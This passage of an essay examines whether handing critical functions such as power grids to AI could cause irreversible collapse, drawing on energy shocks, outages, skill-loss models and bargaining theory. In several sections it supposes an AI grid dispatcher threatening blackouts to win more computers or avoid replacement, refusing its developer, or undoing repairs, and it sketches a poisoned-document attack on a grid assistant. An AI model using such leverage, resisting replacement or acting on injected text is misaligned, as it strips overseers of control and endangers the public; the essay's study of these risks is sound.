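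In March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* that a cut-off of Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3%, assuming that it left the country with 30% less gas. A model of many sectors and countries gave losses of up to about 1%. A simpler model, which used the same kind of formula as the worked example and an elasticity of 0.1, gave 2.2%. The researchers rounded the top of the range up to 3% because their models left out financial trouble and falling consumer demand. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations estimated losses of 6% to 12%.

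Russia began to cut gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022, and the main pipeline stopped at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in previous years, with industry saving 26% and households 17%. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%. But industrial production as a whole fell only slightly, and the paper found no evidence of a substantive cascade into other sectors. One reason is that manufacturers could import gas-intensive products such as ammonia instead of making them. German GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

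That 0.4% understates the cost of the cut-off, because the economy would otherwise have grown. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Bachmann and colleagues compared actual GDP with a forecast that Germany's main research institutes published in spring 2022. Over the four quarters from July 2022, GDP was about 1.9% below that forecast, and the gap reached 3% after a year. They regard this as an upper bound, since the gap also includes the effects of everything else that went wrong in the German economy during that time.

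Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work. But the economist Tarek Hassan, who discussed their paper at a conference, agreed that the prediction had held (*Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, 2023). He added that good policy was key. Forecasts of this type assume that high prices still give people a reason to save gas, and he noted plenty of examples of bad policy.

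The German case is good evidence that losing a vital input need not bring down the rest of the economy. It is weaker evidence about a sudden, deep failure, because Germans had months to prepare, could buy gas from other countries, and cut their use by only a fifth. Moll and colleagues calculate that if gas has a 1% share and an elasticity of substitution of only 0.05, losing 20% of it lowers output by 2.7%. By the same formula, losing half of it would lower output by 36%.

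### A bad update and a blackout

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, which all had trouble on the same morning. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed stayed down, and technicians had to repair many of them individually. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, or about 0.02% of US GDP.

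The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a common-mode failure, in which many organisations failed at once because they used the same software. A map of who supplied whom wouldn't have revealed the risk. Smaller cascades followed inside some of the organisations. Delta Air Lines, for example, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its software for assigning crews couldn't keep up with the backlog.

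The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade. Just after 12:30 p.m. Spanish time, voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Each disconnection pushed the voltage up further, and within about half a minute the grid on the mainland of both countries had collapsed. Portugal's transmission grid was working again after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16, though many customers got their power back sooner.

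The effect on other sectors depended on how much backup power they had. Electric trains and traffic lights stopped at once. Phone networks got worse during the afternoon as the batteries at the masts ran down. Hospitals mostly kept running on generators. Several people died, some from the fumes of a generator at home. The Spanish employers' federation put the cost at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of the country's GDP.

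A failure spreads to another function when it lasts longer than that function's reserves. The 16-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal outlasted the phone batteries but not the hospitals' fuel supplies. A three-week blackout would have reached many more functions, including the diesel deliveries that keep generators running. Engineers could restart the grid fairly quickly partly because France and Morocco still had electricity and could send some.

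### One model in many places

None of these four disruptions began with an AI system, but the CrowdStrike outage is close to what would happen if many organisations relied on one AI model and it failed. Sharing a model could make simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose that five sectors each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five happen in the same month is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. If all five sectors instead use the same model, and a tenth of each sector's failures come from faults in the model that affect all five at once, the chance is a tenth of 1%, or one in a thousand.

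The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but sharing a model makes them happen together. Sharing could also make failures rarer, because a supplier with one widely used model can afford to test it thoroughly and can correct a fault everywhere at once. A society that shares a model might therefore have fewer failures for years and then a much worse one.

Failures can spread through shared software and AI models, which a map of pipes and cables would not show. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review the security of AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and hospitals. They warn that organisations that look independent can share training data, model weights, cloud providers or update channels, so one compromised supplier could expose them all.

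In one hypothetical example, the operators of a power grid use an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a plausible but dangerous switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the response. The failure spreads in two ways, by straining neighbouring parts of the grid and by misleading every tool that reads the corrupted document.

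AI systems could cause trouble together even without a shared fault. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe an electricity market in which AI agents trade power. Even if none of them malfunctioned, the agents might all rush to trade in the same direction and make prices swing wildly, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. Darius and colleagues worked from scenarios and earlier literature, and they write that research on such risks is only beginning.

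Engineers don't yet have a tested way to contain these failures. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists several open problems, including how to map the dependencies between hardware, data, models and the agents that use them. It recommends backups at each of these levels and checkpoints that stop an agent from relying on a doubtful output. Backups use extra computing power and energy, so companies have a reason to do without them.

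The incidents that have happened are much smaller. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists AI agents that wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and disrupted commercial platforms. He expects more, and cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning they leave little slack to notice and correct an error. But Jackson also points to an earlier set of plausible AI accidents whose costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well below a national or global catastrophe.

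There is very little direct evidence on how AI failures spread between sectors. The available evidence is mostly invented scenarios, comparisons with other technologies, and accidents inside single organisations. The lack of large accidents so far is only mildly reassuring, because a shared model can't bring down several critical sectors until those sectors depend on it.

### Breadth and depth in a breakdown

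The table uses the formula from the worked example to compare roughly how breadth and depth affect the fall in total output when the AI fails in three societies. In Gridland, electricity makes up 3% of inputs, and half of it is lost. In Clerkland, the failure affects 70% of inputs, but they fall by only a tenth because staff carry on by hand. The third society combines Clerkland's breadth with Gridland's depth, so 70% of its inputs fall by half.

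| Elasticity | Gridland (narrow, deep) | Clerkland (broad, shallow) | Broad and deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 8% | 48% |
| Near 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% |

If inputs are easy to replace, breadth matters most: Clerkland, with a shallow failure almost everywhere, loses more than Gridland, with a deep failure in one small sector. A society with both breadth and depth loses far more than either. If inputs are hard to replace, Gridland loses more than three times as much as Clerkland. Adding breadth to depth then makes less difference, because the lack of electricity has already stopped much of the other work. Inputs are harder to replace in the first hours of a blackout, which are closer to the bottom of the table, than in the following months, which are closer to the top.

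These numbers support part of the critical-functions claim. Deep dependence on AI in a single chokepoint function could cause an extremely severe breakdown, even if AI did little else. They don't show that the damage would be permanent. In the real cases, services or output recovered, or the economy adapted, within hours to about a year, and national losses were at most a few percent of GDP.

The best argument for the breadth claim is that the elasticity depends on what still works. Germany bought gas from other countries, Japanese firms found new partners, and Spain had help from France and Morocco. As AI failures reach more functions, fewer sectors can supply replacements, and a society that could have survived one long failure might not survive ten. Breadth may therefore matter more for recovery than for the initial damage.

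But all of that help came from outside the failure, often from another country's version of the same function. If many countries had given the same job to the same model, an AI failure could remove that help without spreading to other functions. For example, if every country's grid relied on Gridland's dispatcher, AI would still run only about 1% of the world's functions, but a fault in the dispatcher could leave no neighbour with the electricity to help restart the others. Such a breakdown would become irreversible only if people couldn't run the grids by hand and the grids stayed down for longer than reserves of food, water and fuel could last.

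## Whether people could take the functions back

Whether a catastrophe becomes irreversible depends more on recovery than on the size of the initial failure. A three-month blackout in one city does more lasting harm than a one-day blackout across a continent, because the city runs out of water, medicine and fuel long before the power returns.

### Restart time and reserves

A function is recoverable if people can restart it before those who depend on it run out of reserves. Let $T_f$ be the time people need to restart function $f$ without the AI, and let $R_d$ be how long a dependant $d$ can manage without it. The condition is

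$$T_f < R_d \quad \text{for every } d \text{ that depends on } f.$$

Fallback capacity shortens the restart time, $T_f$, and stocks of food, water and fuel lengthen $R_d$. The restart time includes the hours or days people spend working out what has gone wrong and deciding to stop relying on the AI.

The condition usually fails gradually, and sooner for some people than others. A ten-day power cut would be hard on a farm with its own well, but it could kill a dialysis patient in a city. The repair crews matter most, because they also depend on the systems they are trying to restore. If they run out of food and fuel, or go home to look after their families, restoring power could take far longer or never happen.

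Missing the deadline for one function is a disaster for its dependants, but survivors might still rebuild over years or generations.

### Power and phones

An invented country shows how breadth can lengthen the recovery from a deep failure. It has kept more of its engineers than Gridland did, and the following is true of it:

- With working phones, crews can restart the power grid by hand in four days. Without them, the crews have to drive between substations to agree on each step, and they work at a fifth of that speed.
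- With mains power, technicians can restart a dead phone network in four days. Without it, they also work at a fifth of that speed.
- Phone staff have enough portable generators to keep the repair crews' lines open during a blackout, as long as the network itself is working.
- The water pumps have fuel for seven days.

Suppose AI runs only the grid, and it fails. The phone staff keep the repair crews' lines open, and the crews restore power on day four, when the pumps still have three days' fuel left. If AI runs only the phones and they fail, the power stays on and technicians restore the phones, also in four days.

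Now suppose that AI runs both and both fail together. Each team starts at a fifth of its normal speed and gets faster as the other makes progress. Let $x$ be the share of each network that is working again, $a = 0.2$ the speed at which a team can work without the other network, and $T = 4$ days. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{a + (1-a)x}{T}, \qquad \text{so the restart takes} \qquad T\,\frac{\ln(1/a)}{1-a} \approx 8 \text{ days}.$$

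The water stops a day before the power returns. Each team has the same amount of work to do as before, so the extra four days come entirely from losing the other team's help.

The delay grows if more functions need one another. Suppose that AI also ran fuel deliveries and then road transport, and that each missing function slowed all the teams down by the same factor again. With $n$ functions, the speed becomes $(a + (1-a)x)^{n-1}/T$, and the restart takes this many days:

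| Functions that failed | Teams work at half speed without each other function | At a fifth | At a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 840 |

The bottom row depends on the pessimistic assumption that the slowdowns multiply. If only the scarcest function held the teams back, three or four lost functions would take no longer to restore than two. Real crews would also reconnect the phone exchanges first, which would help both teams. The exact numbers are therefore less believable than the general pattern, which is that recovery takes longer when more functions are lost, especially where fallback capacity is weakest.

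If the teams could do nothing without each other, neither network would ever restart. But if they could work without each other at even 1% of normal speed, both networks would be back in about 19 days.

The example supports part of the breadth claim, since the country recovers in time from one deep failure but not from two. However, power and phones are a tiny part of an economy. Recovery depends mostly on how many of the functions needed for a restart have failed, and that number could be high even in a society that had delegated little else.

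### Ukraine, December 2015

The best-documented case of people taking back a critical function comes from a cyberattack. On 23 December 2015, hackers took remote control of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), they opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies took their control systems offline and sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand, restoring power within six hours.

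The hackers had tried to prevent this. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government account based on interviews with the companies, reports that the hackers wiped computers, disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the substations, and scheduled some backup power supplies to disconnect. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the attack also hit the phone system, which made it much harder for the people restoring power to communicate. This is a small real example of how restarting one function can depend on another.

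The companies restored service within hours, which was what mattered to customers, but more than two months later they were still running the substations manually.

*Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) credits the Soviet-era manual controls that the substations still had. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, praised the staff but warned that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

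The attack was also small. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates its effect on the national power system as low because it reached few of Ukraine's customers and lasted only hours. The rest of the country still had electricity, and the crews knew the equipment. In Gridland, the manual controls might still exist, but hardly anyone would know how to use them.

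SANS also points out that losing the control software doesn't in itself cut off the power. A local distribution system stays in its last state until something changes it, and the SANS analyst had seen many such systems fail without causing an outage. An AI that stopped working might therefore do much less harm than one that gave wrong orders. Gridland would have less time, because its dispatcher also has to match generation to demand from minute to minute.

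### Skills that fade

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on people who supervise automated industrial plants, explains why staff like Ukraine's might disappear. Designers automate a process because people make mistakes, then expect people to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than running the process normally, because something has already gone wrong, but operators who only watch the machine get no practice at running it.

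Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant have usually learned the job by doing it by hand, and their successors won't have that experience. A company could therefore test its manual fallback successfully for years, then lose it when those first operators retire. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

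Medicine provides some recent evidence about AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. They then used it on some days but not others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

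The study looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing those from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. It covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be slight or much larger than the estimate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

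The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients in the two periods differed in age and sex, among other things, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Zhou (2025), a doctor at Stanford, adds that it doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which could greatly affect what they found. She also notes that 19 doctors is a small group, and that their detection rate was low even before AI. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

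Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors still found adenomas in about four fifths as many patients as before. That would be a serious loss for patients, but it is closer to Clerkland's slower work by hand than to Gridland's missing engineers. The comparison ended after three months, so it can't show how much worse the doctors would have become, or whether a few weeks without AI would have restored their skill.

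### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to ask when a gradual loss of skill turns into a collapse. Let $H$ be human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, $D$ the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and $K$ the AI's ability on the same scale as $H$. Skill changes over time according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha\,(H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) \;-\; \beta H D.$$

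The first term represents learning. It contains $1-D$ because people learn only from the tasks they still do, and $1-H$ because they improve more slowly as they approach mastery. Learning also builds on existing skill, so the term is proportional to $H$ plus a small number, $\varepsilon$, for what people can pick up from scratch. The second term represents forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

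Delegation changes too:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma\,(K - H) + \delta D\right].$$

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and when others are already delegating. The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the strength of these two effects. As people lose skill, the AI's lead grows, which can lead them to delegate more and lose skill faster.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people. Average skill stayed above 0.8 as long as the AI's ability was below 0.8. It fell to 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to about 0.05 at 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. Under other assumptions, the threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In the model, better AI destabilises the combination of people and AI.

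The threshold depends on random variation in the simulation, which pushes the simulated people into dependence before the AI's ability reaches 1. Without that variation, the model's equations keep a society with full skill and no delegation stable until that point.

Recovery from near-zero skill is slow because there is almost no skill to build on, much as a country with three surviving engineers can't train a thousand new ones at once. Suppose the AI disappears when nobody has any skill left. Then $D = 0$ and $H = 0$, and skill at first grows at a rate of only $\alpha\varepsilon$, which is 0.0005 per time step with the paper's values of 0.05 and 0.01. Reaching 5% of full skill takes about 36 steps, while going from 25% to 50% takes only 21.

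Park and colleagues claim that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They say in their supplement that skill would take about 2,000 steps to climb from zero to one half, but their equation gives about 92, much closer to the 78 they report elsewhere for recovery with the same $\varepsilon$. If the forgetting rate is 0.05, which is within the range they simulate, people who delegate everything lose 95% of their skill in 60 steps and need about 55 steps without the AI to get back to one half. Recovery in the model is therefore slow, but nowhere near centuries for each decade of delegation.

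How long retraining would take depends on the length of a step, and the paper measures forgetting per session, per week or per month for different skills. Ninety-two steps would take just under eight years if each step is a month, or 92 years if each is a year. Either is too slow for a country with seven days of fuel for its water pumps, so in a breakdown people could rely only on the skill they had kept. In drift, the services keep running, so eight years of retraining might be soon enough if people still had the power to insist on it.

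The model also suggests that practice helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. When the AI's ability is 0.9, making people do a fifth of their tasks without it raises their average skill from 0.16 to 0.31.

The paper calls the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". It says that current evidence supports its rates of forgetting but not the predicted sudden collapse, which long-term studies would have to test. Even the rates are rough, since most, including the endoscopy result, rest on a single measurement each. For aviation, the paper treats the failure of 38% of pilots in a test as a 38% loss of skill. By exam scores, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, but the paper regards such scores as an upper limit on an AI's real competence, so this is hardly evidence that a collapse has begun.

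### The price of switching off

People may be able to switch an AI off and still have good reasons not to. Suppose that officials suspect the AI running their grid of planning something terrible. Let $p$ be the probability that leaving it on leads to a catastrophe, $L$ the number of people who would die in that catastrophe, and $C$ the number who would die because of the shutdown. Counting only expected deaths, switching it off is better if

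$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. If AI ran only the grid, crews could restart it in four days, and the blackout would kill 1,000, officials should shut the AI down once they thought the chance of catastrophe was above 0.01%. If AI also ran the phones, fuel and transport, and a 60-day restart would kill 2 million, they should wait until they thought the chance was above 20%. A warning that led them to estimate a 1% chance would justify the first shutdown but not the second.

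But if the catastrophe would be human extinction, killing 8 billion people, even the shutdown that kills 2 million is worth it at any probability above 0.025%. Still, it is hard to imagine a government doing this. The deaths from the shutdown would be nearly certain and everyone would blame the officials, while nobody could prove that there would have been a catastrophe. People's dependence on a dangerous system can therefore keep it running even when switching it off would save more lives on average.

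Governments also lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The report warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Waiting for stronger evidence gives a system time to gain that control. Meanwhile, more engineers retire, which makes a shutdown more disruptive.

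The obvious remedy is to practice by switching off the AI in one region for a day each year. This would keep a country's crews in training and show how much a real shutdown would cost. But drills that covered one function at a time would miss the worst problem. In the country where power and phones need each other, separate drills would show that each network takes four days to restart, but not that restarting both together takes eight.

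### Rebuilding after a collapse

All of this concerns whether people could restart a function in time to save those who depend on it. Permanent collapse requires much more than failing to do that, because survivors can start again without a deadline. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, more than were alive when people built the first cities.

Several hundred million people already live without mains electricity. A grid failure wouldn't cut off their power, but they would suffer from the loss of medicines, fuel and fertiliser made elsewhere. Survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal, and some would have done the jobs before AI took them over.

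Suppose the survivors lived in 1,000 regions, and each region had a 1% chance of ever rebuilding an advanced society. If the chances were independent, the probability that every region failed would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. But if a shared condition, such as a ruined climate, decided the outcome for all of them at once, that probability would be 99%.

Societies have recovered from terrible losses before. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. The population took well over a century to recover, but kingdoms, universities and the Church survived. Trams were running again on part of Hiroshima's network three days after the atomic bomb. In Greece, the palaces fell around 1200 BC and people stopped writing for about four centuries, until they borrowed an alphabet from the Phoenicians. The Greek case is encouraging because it shows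 that people who have completely lost a skill can relearn it from neighbours who still have it.

These cases may make recovery look easier than it would be. Each of those societies could draw on others that hadn't collapsed, and most medieval Europeans already grew food. Much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach has since been used up, so survivors of a modern collapse would have less of it. Nobody would be left to record a collapse that killed everyone, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that one couldn't happen.

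Still, the counterargument is strong. To be irreversible, a breakdown that only stopped services would have to outlast reserves everywhere and keep every group of survivors from recovering for as long as people lived. A deep failure in a few functions could kill an enormous number of people without coming close to meeting those conditions. Broad dependence on AI would raise the death toll and leave fewer working regions to help the others, but it wouldn't explain why *all* the survivors failed to recover.

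### When something opposes recovery

Repair crews normally have to fix each thing only once, but an opponent could keep undoing their work. Suppose that all 50 of a country's substations are off and its crews can restart ten a day, so they need five days. If something switches off half of the working substations every night, the number working at the end of each day would rise towards 20 and level off. The same initial failure would then cause a permanent shortage instead of a five-day delay.

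E-ISAC and SANS write that the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid wrecked equipment so that the companies couldn't restore the system automatically. Staff brought the power back by working the breakers by hand, which also stopped the hackers from operating them remotely. CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation. This is also good advice for a grid run by AI, because a plan that relies on the AI's own readings could fail when people need it.

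An opponent with physical force would be harder to lock out. Fortland's machines could occupy the substations, arrest the crews or destroy the spare transformers. They could also follow survivors from region to region. Unlike a disaster with no aims, they could look for electric light and radio signals and attack the recovering places first. The regions' chances would then no longer be independent, so the reassuring figure of one in 23,000 would not apply.

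But the objection about self-sufficiency also applies to an AI system that opposed recovery. If the grid stayed down everywhere, its data centres would stop when their own fuel ran out, and survivors in remote places might only have to outlast it. A system that controlled only a few functions would do better to keep the power on and threaten a blackout, which would work only as long as people believed the threat.

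## How much bargaining power control of a function gives

If the AI that runs Gridland's electricity threatened a blackout, people might give it more computers or drop a plan to replace it. How much they would concede depends on what they would lose if the AI stopped cooperating and how soon they could manage without it.

### What a threat to stop is worth

Control of a function gives limited bargaining power, because people have no reason to accept a demand that would leave them worse off than refusing it. Their total loss from refusing is the value the function would have provided until they fully replace it, minus the value of whatever partial replacements they have in the meantime.

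Suppose that the grid is worth $100 million a day. If the AI stops, crews working by hand can immediately supply $40 million of that, which leaves a gap of $60 million a day. They then close the gap by $0.3 million each day, so they need 200 days. The average gap over that time is $30 million, and the total loss is $6 billion. In general, if $g$ is the initial gap and $r$ the rate at which people close it, the most they would give up is

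$$\frac{g^2}{2r}.$$

If people had closed half the gap before the dispute, the ceiling would be $1.5 billion, a quarter as much, because a smaller gap also takes less time to close. The ceiling also falls during a dispute as people close the gap. After 100 days without the AI, they would pay at most $1.5 billion to get it back. A party with leverage therefore gains most by using it before anyone starts building a substitute.

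The holder usually gets less than the ceiling, since it also loses something if cooperation stops.

### Who holds it

If a city depends on a turbine, the turbine's owner has leverage because the owner can refuse to run it. Likewise, if an AI system does what its developer tells it, the leverage belongs to the developer, or to a government that can give the developer orders. The system has leverage of its own only if it can refuse and the developer can't quickly retrain or replace it. In that case, it can threaten the developer as well as others.

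Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which a few AI companies supply much of the world's cognitive labour and can launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying access to applications. He notes that this depends on how easily and cheaply competitors can catch up with the leading models. If they can catch up quickly, $r$ in the formula is large.

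Governments already do something similar with other networks. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how a state with authority over a central point in a network can watch what passes through it or shut opponents out (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

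One of Farrell and Newman's two case studies is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks, though SWIFT would have preferred to stay out of the dispute. SWIFT ran the chokepoint, but the governments that could tell it what to do had the bargaining power.

### Dividing a surplus of 1

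The ceiling doesn't say how much of the possible gain each side gets. One answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the parties to a project arrive one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds to the total. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i) \right],$$

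where $n$ is the number of parties, $B_i$ is the group that arrived before party $i$, and $v$ is what a group can produce by itself.

In the examples below, people and AI together produce a surplus of 1, neither can produce anything alone, and people count as a single party.

- **One essential AI.** Whoever arrives second completes the pair and gets the credit. Each side is second in half the orders, so the AI gets 1/2.
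- **Two interchangeable, independent AIs.** People need either one. An AI gets credit only if people come first and it comes second, which happens in one of the six orders. Each AI gets 1/6, and people get the remaining 2/3.
- **Two copies acting as one.** If the two AIs always agree or refuse together, they are really one party, and they get 1/2 again.
- **Several separate AIs, all essential.** With $m$ of them, nothing works until the last party arrives. All $m+1$ parties are equally likely to be last, so the AIs together get $m/(m+1)$.

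| Arrangement | AIs' combined share | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| One essential AI | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two interchangeable, independent AIs | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Five interchangeable, independent AIs | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Two copies acting as one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two separate AIs, both essential | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Nine separate AIs, all essential | 9/10 | 1/10 |

A backup therefore reduces leverage only if it would keep working when the first system refused. A second copy of the same model protects Gridland against a fire in a data centre, but it doesn't improve Gridland's bargaining position if both copies have the same aims. Separate systems don't improve it either if similar aims lead them to refuse together. Davidson et al.'s advice to buy from several independent suppliers makes sense here too, provided the suppliers really are independent.

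In the last row, nine AIs that each run one essential function together get 90% of the surplus, while a single AI that ran all nine would get only half. The nine get more because each could block everything by itself, so people would have to satisfy nine parties instead of one. But this comparison concerns only how parties divide a fixed surplus, and a single AI in charge of all nine functions would be in a much better position to take power.

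The same arithmetic applies when a system stops obeying its developer. While it obeys, the two count as one party, and the developer gets 1/2. If the system learns to refuse and nobody can replace it, the developer, the AI and everyone else are three essential parties and get 1/3 each. The developer and everyone else each lose 1/6 to the AI, so even a developer with no interest in safety has a financial reason to keep its system obedient.

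The AI's share changes a good deal if people have a fallback or don't act as a single party. If they can produce a fraction $s$ of the surplus without the AI, its share falls to $(1-s)/2$, so a fallback that produces 80% of the surplus leaves the AI with 10%. If the AI can get the electricity and chips it needs from either of two rival countries, it gets 2/3 and the countries get 1/6 each, which is the two-supplier example in reverse.

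### Threats, time and stubbornness

The examples assume that a party which doesn't cooperate stays away, but some parties can do damage instead. If an AI could impose a loss of $d$ on people who refused it, at no cost to itself, its value would rise to $(1+d)/2$. With $d = 3$, it gets 2, twice the whole surplus, and people end up at −1, which is still better for them than the −3 they would get by refusing. In the same way, Fortland's machines could demand far more than the value of their policing.

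Time also favours whoever can wait. In a well-known model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and any deal is worth less to them the longer they take to agree. If they can exchange offers quickly, the first side's share is

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1 + r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates at which delay eats away at the deal's value to each side. If delay costs people 10% a day and the AI 1% a day, the AI gets 10/11, or 91%. A country whose water pumps have seven days' fuel is in a poor position to haggle.

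People must also believe that the party making a threat would carry it out, even though doing so would usually hurt that party too. If Gridland's dispatcher carried out its threat, it would cut off its own data centres, and the survivors would try to destroy it. A company that withheld its AI would lose the revenue, and probably the customer for good. The dispatcher could make its threat more believable by blacking out one district for an hour, but this would also warn people to start work on a substitute.

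Suppose that a blackout would do 100 units of harm, and meeting the AI's demand to prevent it would do 20. If people consider only this demand, they should give in when they think the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. But if they expect giving in to lead to five more concessions of the same size, the total harm from giving in is 120, and they should refuse even if they are certain the threat is real. Governments often reason this way, and some refuse because voters would punish them for giving in.

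### The controllers who walked out

In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter week. Their union's demands would have cost roughly $770 million, and the government had offered about $40 million. The union believed that planes couldn't fly without its members, who took years to train, and few groups of workers could more plausibly have claimed to control a chokepoint function.

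President Reagan gave the striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The government had already prepared a plan. Supervisors, controllers who hadn't joined the strike, and several hundred controllers from the armed forces kept about half of the flights going at first, and more within days. Returning to normal staffing took much longer, perhaps ten years against an official forecast of two. To win, the government needed only a partial replacement that was available immediately, and it had one because many supervisors were former controllers.

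The controllers also had two weaknesses that the size of the loss doesn't reflect. Federal employees had no legal right to strike, so courts could fine the union and jail some of its leaders. The pilots also kept flying. If they had refused too, the government would have had to deal with two essential groups, and military controllers would have been useless.

### A very small import

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. In 2024 the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals, less than 0.001% of its GDP.

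In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year before, and Ford had closed a Chicago car factory for a week because of the shortage. In June the two countries agreed a truce under which China would issue licences faster and the United States would lift restrictions it had imposed weeks earlier on exports such as chip-design software.

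China announced much broader controls in October, covering even foreign products that contained traces of Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States suspended an export rule aimed at Chinese companies' subsidiaries for the same period, and cut a tariff by ten percentage points.

The two governments were also bargaining over soybeans, shipping fees and much else, so it is hard to tell which concession was made in return for which. But the controls clearly gave China leverage far out of proportion to the size of the trade, as we would expect from the formula for scarce inputs.

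They also made other countries look for substitutes. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company planned to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Japan had started earlier, after China held back shipments in 2010, and reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to 60% over the following decade or so. China's leverage from rare earths therefore shrinks as other countries adapt, but slowly enough that China can use it several times.

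### Seven months to remove Claude

A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic tested how much bargaining power control of an AI system gives. Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud until shortly before the dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

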